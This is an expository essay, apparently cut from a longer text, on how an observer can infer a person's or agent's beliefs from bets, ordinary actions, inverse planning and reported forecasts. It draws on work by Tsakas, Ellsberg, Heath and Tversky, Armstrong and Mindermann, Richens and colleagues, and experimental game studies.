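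Suppose the husband takes part in a trial of a new drug. He is equally likely to get the drug or a placebo, and his wife knows these odds but not which he gets. Tsakas calls this second uncertainty a proxy. It is connected with the husband's recovery, but once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had.

The observer can therefore offer her a bet on whether he got the drug that is called off unless he recovers. Whether she wins or loses this bet, her husband is well, so a dollar is worth the same to her either way and its value cancels out. A second bet on the drug is called off unless he stays paralysed. Suppose the bets show that she thinks the probability that he got the drug is 0.80 if he recovers and 0.40 if he doesn't.

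Let q be her credence that he will recover, given that he is in the trial. Her overall credence that he got the drug must be an average of the two answers, weighted by q and 1 − q, and the observer already knows that it is 0.50:

0.80 × q + 0.40 × (1 − q) = 0.50

So q = 0.25, and the rest of her credences follow.

| | He recovers | He stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
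| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The observer wanted to know what her credence in his recovery would have been without a trial. The placebo does nothing, so this equals her credence in his recovery if he got the placebo, which is 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10. The estimate from the insurance was 0.90.

Together with the insurance, this also shows how much she values money in each state. If her credence in his recovery is only 0.10, she would be indifferent about the insurance only if a dollar were worth 81 times as much to her when he is well as when he is not. The numbers are invented, and a ratio of 81 is implausible for a real person, but the calculation shows how far off the usual method could be.

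The method rests on four conditions:

- Once she knows whether her husband has recovered, the wife has no stake in which treatment he got. This would fail if the drug had nasty side effects.
- Some result of the proxy tells her nothing about his recovery. Here, it is that he got the placebo. If knowing about the trial might cheer him up and help him recover, this would fail too, so Tsakas assumes that the husband doesn't know he is in it.
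- She believes the announced odds of 50%.
- Her two answers differ. If she thought the drug useless, she would say 0.50 both times, and every value of q would fit.

If the first condition holds, the observer can test the last one with bets. Bets can sometimes show that one of the others is false, but never that it is true. So Tsakas still needs assumptions that go beyond choices, but they are easier to believe than the one they replace, that the wife has no stake in her husband's health. He compares this with the instrumental variables that economists use when a supposed cause may be correlated with other, unmeasured influences on the outcome. Instead of assuming that the cause is unrelated to those influences, they assume this of another variable, for which the assumption is easier to defend. The observer can also look for a better proxy, such as whether an encouraging diagnosis came from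 an expert or from a charlatan whose predictions are pure noise.

Small errors in her answers change her inferred credence considerably. It would have been 0.14 instead of 0.10 if she had said 0.75 instead of 0.80, and 0.06 if she had said 0.45 instead of 0.40. The weaker she thinks the drug is, the closer her two answers will be, and the more an error in either will change the result.

### Other rules fit the same choices

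Even if a prize is worth the same to an agent in every state, the observer has also assumed that she maximises expected utility. The philosopher Lyle Zynda questioned this assumption in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000). He described a scale of belief from 1 to 10, where the degree of belief b equals 9p + 1 and p is the usual probability.

Nora's 0.75 for rain becomes 7.75 on this scale, and her 0.25 for a dry day becomes 3.25. These add up to 11, but certainty is 10, so they break the rules of probability. They still fit all her choices if we assume that she multiplies the utility of each outcome by her degree of belief minus 1, rather than by her degree of belief. Since b − 1 is 9p, each option then scores nine times its expected utility, and she chooses as before.

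In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg use this kind of example to challenge two common uses of representation theorems: to say what credences are, and to argue that a rational agent's credences must obey the rules of probability. Such a theorem shows only that an agent chooses as if she had credences that obey those rules. It doesn't follow that she has them, because she also chooses as if she had Zynda's degrees of belief and followed Zynda's rule.

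Zynda's example seems to change only the units, just as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. If we subtract the bottom of Zynda's scale and divide by its length, 7.75 turns back into 6.75/9 = 0.75. But some examples of this kind change more than the units. Suppose we say that Nora's degree of belief is p², and that she multiplies each utility by the square root of her degree of belief in that state. Her degrees of belief are then about 0.56 in rain and 0.06 in a dry day. She still makes all the same choices, but she is now nine times as confident of rain as of a dry day, instead of three times. No change of zero and unit can turn one of these descriptions into the other.

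Defenders of the usual description can say that it is simpler. On Maher's version of the definitional view, the correct interpretation is the one that makes best sense of the agent's preferences, and an interpretation that squares her beliefs and then takes their square roots makes no better sense of her preferences. This may be enough for someone who wants to measure beliefs. It is much less useful for proving that credences ought to obey the rules of probability, because our preference for simple descriptions gives Nora no reason to have one sort of belief instead of another.

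David Christensen, in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001), offers a different defence. He drops the idea that preferences define beliefs and assumes instead that if rational agents would rather have a prize depend on one event than on another, they are more confident of the first. This principle excludes rivals that reverse the order, such as one that gives Nora a credence of 0.25 in rain and has her prefer to bet on what she thinks less likely. It doesn't exclude p², which preserves the order. Someone who doubts that rational agents maximise expected utility may also doubt this principle.

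The difficulty may be smaller than it looks, because p and p² may describe the same state of mind if Nora's ranking of events and her choices are the same on both descriptions. Similarly, we could measure planks by the squares of their lengths, as long as we took square roots before adding lengths together, and each plank would still have a definite length. This reply doesn't help with Mr Smith and Mr Jones, because they disagree about which events are equally likely. An observer who lets both the beliefs and the rule of choice vary also faces a wider problem, since behaviour alone can't separate an agent's goals from its planning errors either.

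### When no probabilities fit

Meacham and Weisberg also object that real people's preferences break the axioms. The most famous evidence comes from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One of his examples uses two boxes, each with 100 balls. The first contains 50 red balls and 50 green. The second also contains only red and green balls, but in a proportion you don't know. You name a colour, draw a ball from one of the boxes without looking, and win a prize if the colour matches.

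Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the box whose mix of colours is known. Suppose someone is indifferent between betting on red from the unknown box and taking a known 40% chance of the same prize, and feels the same about green. By Anscombe and Aumann's method, her revealed credences in red and green are 0.4 each. They add up to 0.8, although the ball is certain to be red or green.

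Another example shows that this breaks Savage's sure-thing principle. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. But if yellow also wins on both bets, they prefer "black or yellow", which they know covers 60 balls, to "red or yellow". The principle forbids this reversal because both bets changed in the same way. The first choice requires red to be more probable than black, and the second requires the opposite. State-dependent utility can't explain the reversal, because even if the prize were worth more when the ball is yellow, the change would add the same amount to both bets.

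It is not clear what to conclude about these people's beliefs. Someone who bets on the known box may have a credence of exactly 1/2 in each colour but dislike betting when she doesn't know the odds, so her bet doesn't reveal her credence. Or she may have no definite credence about the unknown box, because she has nothing to base one on. Some economists instead model her as having credences that don't add up to 1, or probabilities about which probability is right.

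People also disagree about whether she is being irrational. Ellsberg thought her caution could be reasonable. The statistician Howard Raiffa replied that she can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to name. She will then have a 50% chance of winning with the unknown box, whatever it contains, so she has no reason to avoid it.

### Betting on what you know

If people simply disliked vague odds, they should also prefer a lottery to a bet on their own judgement, whose odds are nearly always vague. Heath and Tversky tested this in five experiments in *Preference and Belief* (1991). They expected people to prefer betting on their own judgement when they felt knowledgeable, and the lottery when they didn't.

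In the first experiment, 55 students answered 30 general knowledge questions, each with four possible answers, and said how confident they were in each answer, from 25% to 100%. They then chose between betting on their answer and playing a lottery whose chance of winning matched their stated confidence. A student who was 75% confident, for example, could bet on being right or draw a chip from a bag in which 75 of the 100 chips would win. Twenty-six of the students played for money and received $1.50 for each winning bet on ten questions picked at random.

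If the students had been maximising expected utility using the confidence they reported, they would have been indifferent every time. But those playing for money bet on their own answers 29% of the time when their confidence was 50% or less, 42% when it was between 50% and 75%, and 55% when it was 75% or more. For those not playing for money, the figures were 22%, 43% and 69%. In a repeat of the experiment, students still bet on their own answers in most choices on the high-confidence questions when the lottery offered a 6% higher chance of winning.

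These students were usually more confident when they knew more, so the first experiment couldn't separate confidence from knowledge. In a later experiment, 108 students guessed at long shots, such as which film would win the Oscar for best picture. When they thought their guess was more likely wrong than right, they bet on it 61% of the time if they felt they knew the subject and 36% if they didn't.

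Heath and Tversky then looked for students who knew a lot about either politics or football but little about the other. Of the 110 they asked, 25 met this description and 23 took part. Each student predicted 20 election results and 20 football games, and gave a probability for each prediction. The students then ranked sets of three bets from 1 to 3. Each set had one bet on their strong subject, one on their weak subject and one on a lottery, all with the same chance of winning by the student's own estimate. The average rank was 1.64 for the strong subject, 2.12 for the lottery and 2.23 for the weak subject.

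Their preference cost them money. Across all the sets, bets on the lottery would have won 69% of the time and bets on the strong subject only 60%, because the students were more overconfident about the subject they knew well. This overconfidence also counts against the idea that they had more faith in their expert predictions than they reported, since their true confidence would then have been even further from their success rate.

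The last experiment used no reported probabilities. Sixty-eight Stanford students priced bets that paid $15 if a given statement was true. For each statement, another group of students priced a bet on its opposite. A fair price for the two bets together would be $15, or an average of $7.50 each. The students paid an average of $7.12 for bets on familiar topics and $5.96 for bets on unfamiliar ones.

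One pair of statements was about how many undergraduates lived on campus. The median price of a bet that more than 85% of Stanford's undergraduates did was $7.50, and the median price of the opposite bet was $10. For a bet that more than 70% did at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, the median prices were $3 and $7. If we divide these prices by the $15 prize, as de Finetti would, the revealed credences add up to 1.17 for Stanford and 0.67 for Las Vegas. Different students priced each bet, so these totals don't show that any one student was inconsistent. But if price depended only on belief, there would be no reason for the two Stanford bets to cost more in total than the two Las Vegas bets.

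Heath and Tversky explain the results by credit and blame. An expert can take credit for winning a bet and call a loss an upset. Someone who knows nothing about the subject gets little credit for a lucky guess and looks foolish for a wrong one. For example, suppose two people each have a credence of 0.7 that a team will win, and the prize is worth 1 to both of them. The expert gains an extra 0.1 from being right and loses 0.05 from being wrong, so the bet is worth 0.7 × 1.1 − 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.755 to her. The novice gains an extra 0.02 from being right and loses 0.15 from being wrong, so it is worth 0.7 × 1.02 − 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.669 to him. An observer who inferred their credences by matching their bets against a lottery would conclude that they disagree about the team.

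An observer can also make the opposite mistake and take a difference in belief for a taste for certain kinds of bet. Some earlier studies had found that people seem to prefer vague odds when a win is unlikely or a loss is likely. The experimenters made the odds vague by telling people how much confidence to place in an estimate. Heath and Tversky used the same method in a story about an insurer whose best estimate was that a product had a 1% chance of being defective. When told that the insurer was confident in the estimate's precision, 45% of people expected the next estimate to be higher. When told that the insurer was very uncertain, 75% did. With an estimate of 90%, the uncertain version made more people expect the next one to be lower. The wording changed how likely people thought the loss was, so their choices didn't have to reflect a liking for vagueness.

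Heath and Tversky conclude that inferring people's beliefs from their preferences between bets is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible. An observer who knew how much credit and blame mattered to someone could correct for them, as in the example of the expert and the novice. But the observer would have to measure how much they matter without already knowing what the person believes, and a proxy would help only if the person felt equally competent to bet on each of its possible results.

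## How are beliefs inferred from ordinary actions when no bets are offered?

People usually work out each other's beliefs without offering bets. Someone who opens three kitchen drawers in a row probably doesn't know where the scissors are. Ordinary actions like this avoid some of the trouble with bets, which people may place to look like experts. But without a stated prize, the observer has to work out what the person wants as well as what she believes.

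Researchers call the usual method inverse planning. Planning starts from beliefs and goals and arrives at an action, and inverse planning goes the other way. The observer assumes a model of how beliefs and goals produce actions, calculates how likely the action would be under each combination of them, and applies Bayes' rule:

probability of an explanation after the action ∝ its probability before × probability of the action if the explanation is true

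The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer divides each result by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. Psychologists who think people understand each other in roughly this way call their account a Bayesian theory of mind.

### The man who walks past a café

Tom leaves his office to buy coffee. He walks past a café that is open and goes to one further away. He may like the far café better, or he may think the near one is closed.

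Suppose that a coffee from the near café is worth 5 to him. A coffee from the far café is also worth 5 if he has no preference, or 9 if he prefers it. Walking to the near café subtracts 1 from the value of the trip, and walking to the far one subtracts 3. He only has time to try one.

If he has no preference and knows the near café is open, going there is worth 5 − 1 = 4, and going to the far one is worth 5 − 3 = 2. He should choose the near café, but people don't always choose the best option. Many models therefore use a softmax rule, which makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to e^(α × expected utility). If α is 0, he chooses at random, and the larger α is, the more reliably he picks the better option. With α = 1, his chance of going to the far café is e² / (e² + e⁴), or about 0.12.

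If he prefers the far café, going there is worth 9 − 3 = 6, and the chance that he goes there rises to 0.88. If he is sure that the near café is closed, going to the near one is worth −1 to him, and he will almost certainly go to the far one, whichever he prefers.

Before the walk, the observer thinks there is a 30% chance that Tom prefers the far café and, independently, a 20% chance that he thinks the near one is closed.

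| Explanation | Before the walk | Chance of going to the far café | Product | After the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference, knows the near café is open | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.067 | 0.14 |
| Prefers the far café, knows the near one is open | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.211 | 0.45 |
| No preference, thinks the near café is closed | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.133 | 0.28 |
| Prefers the far café, thinks the near one is closed | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.060 | 0.13 |

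The walk raises the probability that Tom thinks the near café is closed from 20% to 41%, and the probability that he prefers the far one from 30% to 58%.

The next day, Tom stops at the window of the near café, sees people drinking coffee inside, and walks on to the far one. He now knows that the near café is open, so he can't be passing it because he thinks it is closed. The probability that he prefers the far café rises to 91%. The observer should also lower the probability that Tom thought the near café was closed on the first day, from 41% to 26%. If he had gone into the near café on the second day instead, that probability would have risen to 60%.

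These percentages measure the observer's confidence that Tom has a certain belief, not Tom's own credence, which the observer could also try to infer. Let c be his credence that the near café is open, so that going there is worth 5c − 1 to him. If he has no preference and always picks the better option, he will walk past only if 5c − 1 is at most 2, which means that c is at most 0.6. If he prefers the far café, he will walk past whatever c is, because the near café can't be worth more than 4 to him and the far one is worth 6. His walk then reveals nothing about c, though he may have a definite credence. Someone who offers bets can change the price until the agent is indifferent, but an observer who only watches can't adjust the agent's options.

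The inference also depends on how reliably Tom picks the better option. With α = 0.25 instead of 1, the first walk would raise the probability that he thinks the near café is closed to only 29%, because a careless man might walk past for no reason.

### Ignorance and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) applied inverse planning to people who have false beliefs and give in to temptation. Its agents walk around a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop.

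They modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the agent's impatience. Suppose k is 1 and the delay is in days. Then $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31, or about 3.2, and $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32, or about 3.4. The agent therefore plans to wait for the larger sum, but changes its mind on the thirtieth day.

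An agent that doesn't foresee giving in to temptation sets out for the vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. An agent that does foresee it takes a longer route to avoid the doughnuts. But the longer route also passes a noodle shop, so the agent may instead have wanted noodles, found the shop closed, and settled for the café. Evans and his co-authors' program weighs these explanations together by assigning a joint probability to the agent's tastes, beliefs, impatience and carelessness.

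They then compared its results with people's judgements. In the first experiment, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate beliefs and had seen two earlier walks that suggested the walker liked the vegetarian café. These participants gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

In the second experiment, people had neither piece of information and wrote their own explanations. Thirty-one explained the walk that ended in the doughnut shop, and 40 explained the detour. For both walks, the program and the people agreed on the three leading explanations, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. Many people wrote, for instance, that the walker had not known about the closer doughnut shop.

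In the third, 50 people saw a walker go to the doughnut shop twice and the vegetarian café once. 54% of them (plus or minus 7 points) thought he preferred the vegetarian café, and the program gave this a probability of 59%. A version of the program that didn't model temptation inferred that he preferred doughnuts, and had to treat the café trip as a random slip. The 54% only weakly supports the model with temptation, because its margin of error includes an even split.

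These experiments tested whether the program's inferences matched people's, which may be wrong. The walkers were invented, so they had no real beliefs to check. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard as a priority.

### Keys, boxes and sentences about belief

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) examines how people judge sentences such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1." A hundred Americans watched a player cross a maze to collect one of four gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, each of which opened only with a key of its own colour, and some keys were inside closed boxes. The player knew what was in every box, but the participants didn't. Each participant watched 9 of the 18 scenarios, stopping at several points to say which gems the player might be after and to rate two sentences from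 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true).

In one scenario, the player picks up a red key, which only one of the gems requires. To reach that gem, the player also needs a blue key. When the player then walks past box 1, participants conclude that the player doesn't believe there is a blue key in it. This inference is like the one about Tom, but more secure, because picking up the red key has already shown which gem the player wants.

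A program that used inverse planning matched these ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.92 (a perfect match would be 1). A simpler program, which assumed that the player always moves physically closer to the gem, had a correlation of 0.04 when given the same starting assumptions. It couldn't account for a player walking away from a gem to fetch a key.

Unlike with the walkers on the restaurant map, the experimenters knew what this player believed, because they had put the keys in the boxes themselves. The participants' ratings correlated with the truth at 0.64. Even a perfect observer would have scored below 1, because some of the ratings came before the player had done much.

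The program matched people best when it gave every sentence a 50% chance of being true at the start. When it treated every arrangement of keys as equally likely, the correlation fell to 0.86. But a careful observer would give "there is a red key in box 1 or box 2" a higher starting probability than "there is a red key in box 1", because it is true in more arrangements. People may have been rating how strongly the player's actions supported each sentence, rather than how likely it was to be true.

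*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, drops the assumption that the player knows everything. The player now spreads its credence over the possible arrangements of keys and rules some out when it opens a box, so it can be wrong. Suppose the player needs a blue key, goes straight to box 3 and finds it empty. Until then, it must have thought the key was in box 3. If it now goes past box 2 to reach box 1, it probably thinks box 1 is more likely than box 2 to hold the key.

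To judge a sentence, the program translates it into a claim about the player's credence. "Believes" requires a credence of at least 0.75, "might" at least 0.20 and "must" at least 0.95. The researchers chose these thresholds to fit people's ratings. By this standard, Lottie believed that her lottery ticket would lose, because her credence was 0.9999. Williamson denies that she believed it, so the everyday meaning of "believes" can differ from the philosopher's.

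For this version, one group of people wrote sentences about the player's beliefs and another group rated them. The program's results again correlated highly with the ratings. Versions with parts of the model removed did worse, as did the language models GPT-4o and Gemini Pro.

### Can simplicity separate goals from mistakes?

All these programs rely on a fixed model of how agents turn beliefs and goals into actions. Even when that model is correct, many different beliefs may fit the evidence. Nittka and Booth (2008), in *A Method for Reasoning about Other Agents' Beliefs from Observations*, studied agents that sincerely report some of their beliefs after hearing new information and revise their beliefs by a rule the observer knows. Suppose someone hears it is raining and then says the match is off. She may have believed that rain would stop the match, or she may have already known it was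 off. Nittka and Booth point out that if any initial state of belief explains what the observer has heard, infinitely many do.

The problem is worse if the observer doesn't know how the agent makes decisions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number for how much the agent wants to take each action in each situation. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, a complete rule for what to do in every situation. All of the agent's skill and mistakes are in the planner.

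An observer who knows an agent's whole policy, and so can predict everything it will ever do, still can't work out what it wants from the policy alone. Whatever reward function the observer picks, some planner (a rule that turns reward functions into policies) turns it into exactly this policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the same policy every time.

A sensible observer would reject most of these explanations as far-fetched and look for the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help. Here are three absurd explanations of everything Tom does:

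- He wants nothing, and would do the same things whatever he wanted.
- He wants to do exactly what he does at each moment, for its own sake, and does it.
- He wants to avoid doing exactly what he does at each moment, and always picks the action he wants least.

They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. If an explanation fits Tom, running its planner on its reward function reproduces his policy, so the explanation can't be much simpler than the policy. Each of the absurd explanations needs only the policy and a few extra lines, so they are all close to the simplest possible.

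The true explanation probably needs more detail, because it must include how and when Tom makes mistakes, and human mistakes are complicated. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of their case but don't prove it, and they call it a conjecture.

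Another part doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both halves of the true explanation gives an agent who wants the opposite of what Tom wants and always plans to get the opposite of what it wants. The two reversals cancel out, so the policy is the same, and describing them takes only a little more code. So simplicity can't even distinguish what Tom wants from its exact opposite. This assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the true explanation is a single character.

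Several people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward function should be required to be about equally complex. This would exclude the three absurd explanations above, but not a mixture that uses one of them for half of all situations and another for the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason why the true explanation would be simpler than such mixtures.

### What this means for beliefs

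The result about goals also applies to beliefs. A planner can contain false beliefs along with other mistakes. If we instead treat beliefs as a separate input to the planner, the same one-line proof works, since a planner could produce Tom's policy whatever beliefs it was given.

An example from the same paper shows that an agent's actions may not reveal its beliefs even when it makes no mistakes. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, a full house, and he can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and believe that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

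Let p be her credence that she has the better hand, and let w be the value to her of winning the money, with −w the value of losing it. If folding is worth 0, calling is worth

p × w − (1 − p) × w = (2p − 1) × w

If Alice wants the money, w might be 1, and with p = 0.9 calling is worth 0.8. If she wants Bob to win, w might be −1, and with p = 0.1 calling is again worth 0.8. She would call with the same enthusiasm in both cases, so her call doesn't show whether she is nearly sure that she will win or nearly sure that she will lose.

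An observer who could look inside Alice's head might do better. If her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's behaviour, she probably wanted the money. But the observer would first have to know which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob's behaviour.

### Are modest assumptions about people enough?

Armstrong and Mindermann think inference is still possible, because people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they include a view about what counts as reasonable behaviour.

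One could reply that such assumptions are modest and justified. People usually move towards what they want, their wants are fairly stable, and they generally know about things that happen in front of them in daylight. These assumptions are enough to exclude all three absurd explanations of Tom's behaviour. They also help with Alice, since an observer could watch what she does when she has seen Bob's cards. If she folds when he has the tens and calls when he doesn't, she wants the money.

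The reply handles absurd explanations better than ordinary ones. In the third experiment with the restaurants, every explanation assumed that the walker was more or less pursuing what he wanted, but whether he seemed to prefer doughnuts still depended on whether the observer allowed for temptation. Observing more walks might not have settled the question, because someone who gives in to the same temptation every day looks very much like someone who wants doughnuts.

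Psychologists can supply more detailed assumptions, but they also have to interpret behaviour to get them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that people disagree about which choices are rational. Some change their minds after hearing the other side's arguments.

These disagreements are probably less serious for simple beliefs than for goals. Two observers may argue about whether Tom is foolish to walk so far for coffee, but they can agree that after looking through the window he knows the near café is open. They can rely on where he looked, and that evidence doesn't depend on what he wants. The difficulty returns when the only evidence of a belief is a long plan, because the observer has to decide which steps were sensible and which were mistakes.

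### What a competent agent's choices reveal

An observer who knows an agent's goals, and knows that the agent is good at achieving them, can work out from its behaviour approximately how likely each action is to lead to each result in its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove this in *General agents contain world models*.

For example, a robot can push a sticky door that opens with probability 0.3 on each push, but an observer doesn't know this probability. He gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can turn left, then push the door on ten separate occasions and open it at most k times. Or it can turn right, then push the door on ten separate occasions and open it more than k times. The robot can't control how often the door opens, so it should turn in the direction that gives it the better chance of achieving the goal. The observer sees which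 way it turns, then repeats the test with a larger k.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

A perfect robot turns right until k reaches 3, then turns left. The observer divides 3 by the number of pushes and gets 0.3. He was a little lucky, because the robot would have switched at the same point for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35. More pushes would narrow the range. The choices work much like bets on the door, with reaching the goal as the prize.

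Real agents make mistakes. Richens and colleagues measure these by a failure rate δ: for each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Suppose δ is 0.5. At k = 2, the robot may already turn left, since its chance of success is then 0.38, more than half of the 0.62 it would have by turning right. At k = 3, it may still turn right, since 0.35 is more than half of the 0.65 it would have by turning left. By k = 4, it must turn left. The observer's estimate will therefore be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

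In general, if p is the true probability and n is the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle, the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The robot first turns left or right, then goes to the door and gets a result for each push, so a goal with ten pushes has 21 steps. With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, the formula limits the error to 0.20 for ten pushes and 0.02 for 1,000. With 1,000 pushes, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent would reveal the probability to within 0.05. For agents that rarely fail, the error shrinks even faster as the goals get longer.

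The proof needs several conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities never change.
- The agent has at least two actions and can see the full state of the environment.
- It always does the same thing when it has the same goal and the same history.
- Its failure rate is below 1 for the goals that the observer uses, and these have more than one step.

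The last condition matters because an agent that cares only about the next moment reveals nothing about the probabilities. Suppose that pushing, pulling and kicking the door were all equally likely to open it. Any of them would then be the best choice for an agent that wants the door open now, whether each worked 1% of the time or 99%.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the last condition, but the procedure still worked quite well. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in the probabilities was 0.066 when the observer used goals of up to 10 steps and 0.034 with goals of up to 50.

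For agents with only 500 steps of experience, the average error was 0.157 with goals of up to 50 steps and 0.155 with goals of up to 600. The error probably stayed high because these agents had poor estimates of the probabilities, and the procedure recovered those estimates. The agents planned from a model they had learned, but the procedure used only their choices.

### A model of the environment, or the agent's beliefs?

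The theorem is about the real environment. A competent agent has to choose as if it had roughly the right probabilities, so its choices carry information about them. Savage's theorem doesn't establish this, since one might be able to find credences and utilities that fit even an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. But the result from Richens and colleagues doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan, and they say it supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

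They do suggest getting closer to the agent's beliefs by assuming that it is competent by the standards of its own model of the world, even if that model is wrong. The same procedure then recovers the agent's model, with the same limit on the error. This assumes less than Savage did, because the agent can still plan imperfectly, but the observer now has to assume that the agent has such a model and acts on it fairly consistently. He also can't measure success by the agent's own standards, as he can success in the real world, and Armstrong and Mindermann's problem comes back if he has to infer the agent's goals as well.

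Even then, the observer learns only what the agent expects to happen after each action. If two things always change together, the agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other, so its choices need not reveal any belief about that. The agent can also do well while ignoring rare events. If a door jams permanently once in a million pushes, a robot that has never considered this will do almost as well as one that has. An agent that knows its environment but plans badly may also have beliefs that the procedure misses.

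The theorem also doesn't cover Tom's belief that the near café was closed or the player's beliefs about what is in the boxes, because neither of them could see the facts those beliefs were about. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), is about agents that can see only part of their environment.

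## Do agents act on the beliefs they report?

When an agent can answer questions, an observer can compare the beliefs it reports with its actions. Economists have mostly done this with games played for money. The rules fix what each outcome pays, so an experimenter can work out which move would earn a player the most on average if her reported belief about her opponent were right. Economists call this move the best reply to her belief.

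Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, put 28 students into pairs, and each pair played the same game 60 times. Both players chose green or red at the same moment. The first player's points were:

| | Opponent plays green | Opponent plays red |
|---|---|---|
| She plays green | 6 | 3 |
| She plays red | 3 | 5 |

Her opponent got the rest of the 8 points. If p is her credence that her opponent will play green, then playing green is worth 6p + 3(1 − p) and playing red is worth 3p + 5(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 0.4, so her best reply is green if p is higher and red if it is lower.

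Before each move, the players wrote down how likely they thought their opponent was to play each colour. The experimenters paid for these forecasts by a scoring rule, a formula that rewards honest reports. A player who gave probability r to the colour her opponent played received 10 − 10(1 − r)² cents. Suppose her credence in green is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 earns her an expected 0.7 × 9.1 + 0.3 × 5.1 = 7.9 cents, while reporting 1 earns her an expected 7 cents. Reporting 0.5 would guarantee her 7.5 cents, which might tempt a very cautious player, but there was little sign that players did this.

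About three quarters of the 1,680 moves were best replies to the reported beliefs. Random moves would have matched half the time. Nyarko and Schotter also tried assuming that players expected the opponent to repeat the last move, or to play each colour as often as before. Only about 55% of moves were best replies under either assumption. The experimenters therefore learned something about the players' moves from the reports that they didn't learn from the history of the game.

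However, the reports predicted opponents' moves slightly less well than that history did. Players earned an average of $4.26 for their forecasts and would have earned $4.43 by always reporting how often the opponent had played each colour so far. One referee suggested that players might be choosing their moves by some other rule and then reporting beliefs that justified those moves. Nyarko and Schotter replied that if the other rule were a best reply to the opponent's past average, the moves would have fitted that average as well as they fitted the reports, and often they didn't. Players could still have been using a rule nobody had thought of.

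### Why the rates differ

Other experiments found a weaker connection. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 games with three options for each player, and report what they expected their opponents to do. Only about half of the moves were best replies to the beliefs people reported. People seemed to think more deeply about their opponents when reporting beliefs than when choosing moves, as if they saw the game differently in the two tasks.

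Rey-Biel (2005), in *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, got 73% with games of the same size. His 80 participants, none of them economists, each played ten games once. In one of the games, a player could win these amounts:

| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays centre | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | £4 | £2 | £1 |
| Middle | £5 | £11 | £4 |
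| Down | £7 | £8 | £10 |

Rey-Biel asked the players how many of their ten possible opponents would choose each option. Someone who answered seven for left, two for centre and one for right could expect £3.30 from up, £6.10 from middle and £7.50 from down, so her best reply was down.

We can't compare the percentages directly, because a random move is more likely to be a best reply when there are fewer options. Suppose some moves follow the reported belief and the rest are random. With two options, half of the random moves will be best replies by luck, so a rate of 75% means 50% of moves follow the belief. With three options, a third of the random moves will be best replies, so a rate of 52% means 28% of moves follow the belief, and a rate of 73% means 60% do. By this rough measure, Rey-Biel's players followed their reported beliefs more often than Nyarko and Schotter's.

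Even this correction may overstate how often Rey-Biel's players acted on their beliefs. In the game above, middle pays more than up whatever the opponent does, so up can never be a best reply. A player who notices this and tosses a coin between middle and down will make the best reply half the time without any belief about her opponent. In the eight games that players could solve by ruling out bad options in this way, between 71% and 84% of moves were best replies. In the two games with no such options, the rates were 48% and 55%.

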